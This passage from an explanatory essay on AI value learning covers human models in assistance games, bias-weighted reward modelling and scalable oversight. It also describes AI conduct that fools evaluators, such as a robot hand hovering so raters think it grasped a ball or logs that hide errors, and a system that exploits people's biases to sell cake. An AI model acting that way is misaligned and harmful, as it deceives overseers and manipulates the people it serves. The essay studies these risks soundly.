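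The agent-based model also transferred better to drivers it had not trained on, but several of these drivers were slower than the original, which made merging easier. The experiment measured how well the robot drove. It did not test whether the robot had learned what the driver wanted, so it is evidence about building a good P but not about finding R.

### Helping people build houses

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares human models in an assistance game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see, so the assistant has to infer the design from what she does and help her build it. The assistant trains with a simulated person, so the choice of human model determines what it learns to expect from real people.

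They compared eight models. Two maximize reward, one of them with noise that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitate recordings of five real people, who built houses in nine sessions alone and nine with an expert helper. Three hybrids search for rewarding moves while staying close to what an imitation model predicts. The table shows the imitation and hybrid models that used all the recordings. Prediction error is cross entropy, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people did.

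| Human model | Error in predicting people who build alone | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward maximizer | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximizer that plans by search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Hybrid | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The reward maximizers build much faster than people and predict them badly. The imitation model predicts single actions best, but its small errors accumulate until it falls far behind. The hybrid predicts almost as well and builds at about a human pace. Its designers tuned how closely it follows the imitation model. With more imitation it predicted slightly better but built too slowly, and with less it built too fast.

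Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight human models, then tested each assistant with all eight. The hybrids produced the best assistants, and the reward maximizers produced the worst. With the hybrid in the table, the assistant built 26% of the house itself and reduced the simulated person's block placements and removals from 245 to 179.

Sixteen real people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the first assistant than alone. Several liked how it responded to corrections, removing similar blocks after someone removed one or two wrong ones.

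No participant used an assistant trained with a reward maximizer, so only the simulations show that the hybrid human model was the better choice. The study does show that a model fitted to five people can produce an assistant that helps sixteen others.

### Do learned models transfer to unknown goals?

Within one kind of task, a learned human model can help a system infer new goals. In simulation, Reddy and colleagues' learned model of false beliefs, Shah and colleagues' planner and Schwarzer and colleagues' network all helped to infer rewards that the system had not been given. The Minecraft study extends this to real people. Its assistant used a human model learned from players whose blueprints the researchers knew, then helped with houses it had never seen.

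None of these experiments applied a model of real people learned on one kind of task to a very different one, and the real participants were all pursuing goals that researchers had set. People may make different mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Someone sent to fetch a salad feels little temptation from the cake next to the till. Suppose people sent to fetch salad come back with cake 2% of the time, and people sent to fetch cake do so 98% of the time. A system that learned from these errands and started at even odds would be 98% sure, after seeing the woman in the canteen choose cake once, that she prefers it, when she actually prefers salad. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and a value difference of 1 would make it only 73% sure.

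The training data would therefore need to include people giving in to temptation, with labels that record what they really wanted. For errands, the labels come from the instructions, but when people choose their own lunch, someone has to decide whether the cake was a lapse.

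## Can a language model's knowledge of people correct the assumption?

A language model could help with that decision. Its training text is full of accounts of people giving in to temptation, misjudging odds and regretting what they bought, so its world model, P, already covers many of the mistakes that a hardcoded human model, Q, leaves out. The grocery assistant's value inference never used this kind of knowledge. Researchers have proposed using a language model in value inference, either to judge how far to trust a person's choice or to work out what she thought she was judging.

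### Trusting some choices less

Horter and colleagues keep the standard formula for comparisons but give each comparison its own β. One of their examples is a well-known psychology puzzle in which people read that Linda studied philosophy and cares deeply about social justice. They then say whether she is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, although it cannot be more probable than the first. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to reward the mistake.

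To prevent this, a language model (the detector) first estimates D, the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice. A logistic rule then turns D into β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k determines how sharply β falls around that point. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. If D is 0.5, β is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 0.05, and the comparison has very little effect on training. If D is 0.3, β is about 0.95.

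In the antibiotics example, raters picked the agreeing answer 60% of the time, although on reflection they valued the correction 1 point more. If D is 0.5 when a rater picks the agreeing answer and 0.3 when she picks the correction, the reward model scores the correction 3.3 points higher. The standard model scored the agreeing answer 0.41 points higher.

The rule now gets the sign right but not the size. It sets β after seeing which answer the rater picked, so the formula no longer describes how she chooses. In this example, the formula's probabilities for her two possible choices add up to 1.42 instead of 1. It makes more sense to treat the rule as a way of weighting votes. With these values of D, one vote for the correction counts as much as 20 votes for the agreeing answer.

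Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger biases. The smaller, called BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They then simulated human raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to score well on it.

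On CogBias, the untrained model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. The table shows its accuracy after training with different mixtures of labels.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Accuracy with β fixed at 1 | Accuracy with β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did as badly as β = 1. Adjusting β gave 49.2% accuracy on BRU, compared with about 10% for fixed values. The untrained model scored 8.3 points lower than the model with adjusted β, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not significant. The training did not significantly change the CogBias model's performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

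In a further test on BRU, accuracy was 9.4% when β depended only on whether the question was likely to trigger a bias, and 54.6% when it depended only on the answer the rater had picked. Lowering β for a whole question weakens the votes for both answers equally, so the majority still wins. The method works because the detector identifies the answer to distrust, which in these data is the wrong one. The researchers did not compare the method with training on the detector's verdicts alone, so the results don't show that the simulated raters contributed anything.

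People also supplied a good deal by hand. The data was sorted by type of bias, using lists that psychologists had already drawn up. CogBias used 20 labeled examples of each bias to find the types on which the detector was systematically wrong, and reversed the detector's scores for those types. The researchers also needed the correct answers to build the pairs and to choose k and θ, and nobody has the correct answer for the woman in the canteen.

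### Modeling what the rater believed she saw

A rater can also reason well from a false belief about what the AI did, such as believing that an installation was clean because the log left out an error. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose interpreting her feedback as a judgment of what she believed the AI had done. In the early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If the learning algorithm accounts for this belief, their approval becomes evidence that they value grasping the ball rather than hovering near it.

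Lang and Forré describe behavior by its features, which are the properties a person cares about. The person gives each feature a value, and

her rating = Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present) × (its value)

true value = Σ (how strongly the feature is present) × (its value)

A learner that knows what a person believes can work out the person's values from their ratings and then apply those values to what really happened. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, with made-up numbers, working code is worth 3 to a code reviewer and a security vulnerability is worth −5. She rates a working program at 3 because she misses its vulnerability. A learner that knows she missed it can infer what working code is worth to her, but not how she values vulnerabilities. Even a reward function that favors vulnerabilities would fit her feedback.

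Now suppose she reviews a second program, notices a similar vulnerability and rates it −2. The learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −5 and lower its estimate for the first program from 3 to −2, even though she missed the flaw there. A standard reward model assumes she noticed both vulnerabilities. It therefore treats the ratings as different scores for the same features and estimates their average, 0.5.

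In Lang and Forré's terms, the ambiguity left by the feedback consists of every change to the feature values that would alter the true value of some behavior without altering any of her ratings. The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behavior can be built by adding and subtracting the combinations of features that she believed she saw. This can happen even if she misjudges many cases, as long as she sometimes recognizes each kind of problem.

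Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can also help. In another of their examples, a robot hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button, but the evaluator sees the grid only from below. A reward function could favor a press in one position and penalize a press in the mirror-image position by the same amount, and her feedback would not reveal this. If the designer assumes she values mirror-image positions equally, her feedback determines her values completely.

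All of this requires knowing which features she uses and what she believes, and no designer has that information. Lang and Forré therefore introduce a weaker requirement called belief model covering. One model covers another if, whatever values the person has, it can reproduce both her ratings and the true values, possibly using quite different features. They prove that a covering model gives the right values if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. However, a more flexible model may leave more ambiguity than the true one, so a designer can't just add features until everything is covered.

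One proposal is to build a covering model from the internal activity of a large language model. Other research has found that many human concepts correspond to simple directions in that activity, so the activity may contain the evaluator's features in some form. The designer would run the language model twice. The first run processes everything that happened. The second should represent the situation as the evaluator sees it. For this run, the designer could give the model only what she saw, use an earlier and less capable version, or add an instruction to the prompt such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator". The designer then fits values to the second run so that they predict her ratings, and applies those values to the first.

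Lang and Forré call the imitation of the evaluator's view the most speculative part of their proposal. A language model can write what a person would say without its internal activity resembling what that person believes. In the code example, the imitation has to miss the first vulnerability. If the model still detects it internally while playing the reviewer, the learner again averages 3 and −2. The proposal rests on theorems and small worked examples, and Lang and Forré leave experiments to future work.

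### How well do language models know people?

Both proposals depend on a language model knowing how people think and choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. They compared models' predictions with people's choices and with the rational rule of taking the gamble with the highest average payoff.

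People's choices correlated with the rational rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about people's choices, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94, but with the real choices at only 0.61. Stronger models tended to predict more rational behavior. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen. This suggests that the problem was partly how the model applied its knowledge, not only what it had learned.

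They also tested the kind of inference that a machine uses Q to make. Language models compared 47 decisions by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular candy. For instance, taking one candy instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. But people's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with that of a model that applies Bayes' rule and assumes the chooser is Boltzmann-rational. People interpret one another as more rational than they are, and the language models did the same. A designer who replaced Boltzmann rationality with a language model's judgment might therefore end up with much the same Q.

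Those models were from early 2024. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model at predicting a person's missing answer on a personality questionnaire from their other answers was right 49% of the time. For economic games, the best model's predictions of a person's next move from their earlier moves were off by an average of 17.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of this error is probably unavoidable, since people are not perfectly consistent.

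Predictions from the leading general-purpose models also varied too little, only 53% to 70% as much as real responses. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reached 93% but ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals. Huang and colleagues then trained two models on about 650,000 examples of human behavior. This improved their predictions of the distribution of a population's answers by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%. Predicting individuals matters more for value learning, because knowing that many people buy cake on impulse does not show whether this shopper did.

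The benchmark does not test whether current models still overestimate human rationality, so it is unclear how far the 2024 result applies to them. It does show that these models have limited knowledge of individuals, which a detector would need to tell whether a particular person's choice was a lapse or a matter of taste.

### Whose idea of a bias?

Even a perfect predictor of people's choices would need a standard for calling a choice biased. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out getting that standard from behavior alone. A language model's training text also includes people's opinions about which choices are mistakes. Using those opinions seems to avoid the theorem, but a designer who trusts them is still making a normative assumption, which the language model makes easier to overlook.

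The assumption can have a large effect. Suppose a grieving user asks a chatbot for advice and most raters prefer a gentle answer to a blunt one. If the detector treats this preference as a bias, with D at 0.5 for gentle choices and 0.3 for blunt ones, one vote for the blunt answer offsets 20 for the gentle one, even though the raters' choices may reflect their true preferences.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defense for the Linda puzzle, where probability theory settles which answer is right and most people would accept the correction once they understood it. It is much weaker for the cake example, because experiments can show that placing cake next to the till increases sales, but not that a particular woman would have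 been better off with salad. Instead of discounting doubtful comparisons automatically, a designer could send them back to the raters with an explanation of the suspected bias. This would leave the decision with the raters, although a persuasive explanation might sway them too.

Detectors may also be better at recognizing mistaken beliefs, the easier kind of case, than distorted preferences. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments that psychologists and economists designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, advanced large models often gave rational answers. On questions about preferences, models became more human-like as they became larger or more advanced. So a detector may recognize a mistake about probability but share the biases that distort people's preferences.

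Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested how wording affects models' own choices by asking 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of a product. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested pleasure, for instance by calling the purchase a treat, as when it suggested a practical need. Using larger models or step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect. The theory they tested predicts that such cues make quality matter more and price matter less to people, but only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. A detector could therefore be swayed by the same wording as the raters but for different reasons, which would make its mistakes hard to predict from human psychology.

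### Mistakes the detector shares

If the detector and the AI system in training come from similar data, they may have the same blind spots, and the system could learn whatever biased behavior the detector misses. Horter and colleagues found that adjusting β helped much more when the detector was accurate. It improved the trained model by more than 80 percentage points over fixed β for the 21 biases that the detector recognized with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognized with less than 55% accuracy.

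The method was still useful in the CogBias experiment, even though the detector and the trained model were both versions of Mistral-7B. The untrained model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly, while the detector, after calibration, identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. Horter and colleagues suggest that a language model can recognize a bias more easily than avoid it because its training text discusses biases explicitly. Where the detector's accuracy was close to chance, the trained model did no worse than one trained with a fixed β.

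They also added random noise to the detector's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%. The average benefit when the detector was right still exceeded the average damage when it was wrong, but only by 12%. They calculated this from the values of β and did not retrain the model with the noisy scores. Random noise is also a mild test, because a system trained against the detector would learn to exploit errors that recur. The model had little opportunity to do so in these experiments because it could only answer A or B. A chatbot that writes whole paragraphs has far more ways to flatter people without being scored as biased.

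### Knowledge that a system can exploit

Armstrong and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model of human irrationality also helps a system exploit that irrationality. Suppose the system that runs the canteen earns more from cake than from salad. If it knows only that the woman prefers salad, it has to offer her a better cake or a lower price to change her order. If it also knows that placement affects her choice, it can raise her cake purchases from 20% of lunches to 70% by moving a tray, without making the cake better or cheaper.

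One reply is that a system with a good P can already predict what she will buy wherever the tray stands, whether or not anyone has labeled the effect a bias. Using that knowledge in Q as well adds little to the system's ability to exploit the effect and may remove its reason to do so. The heroin machine gave her the drug because P predicted that she would then say yes, and Q treated that yes as 80% reliable. If a language model corrected that figure to anything below 60%, the yes would leave the probability that she likes heroin below one half, and the machine would no longer gain by giving her a dose. The correction therefore doesn't have to reach the right figure, which is 50% because she says yes after a dose whatever her tastes.

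This reply is weaker when designers collect new data about human mistakes to improve Q, because the same data can improve P. They could limit the risk by keeping that data in the reward model and giving the acting system only a score, although that system might still discover some biases through training. Correcting Q also doesn't protect the woman in the canteen if the system's goal is to sell cake, because such a system would use her values only to predict what she will buy.
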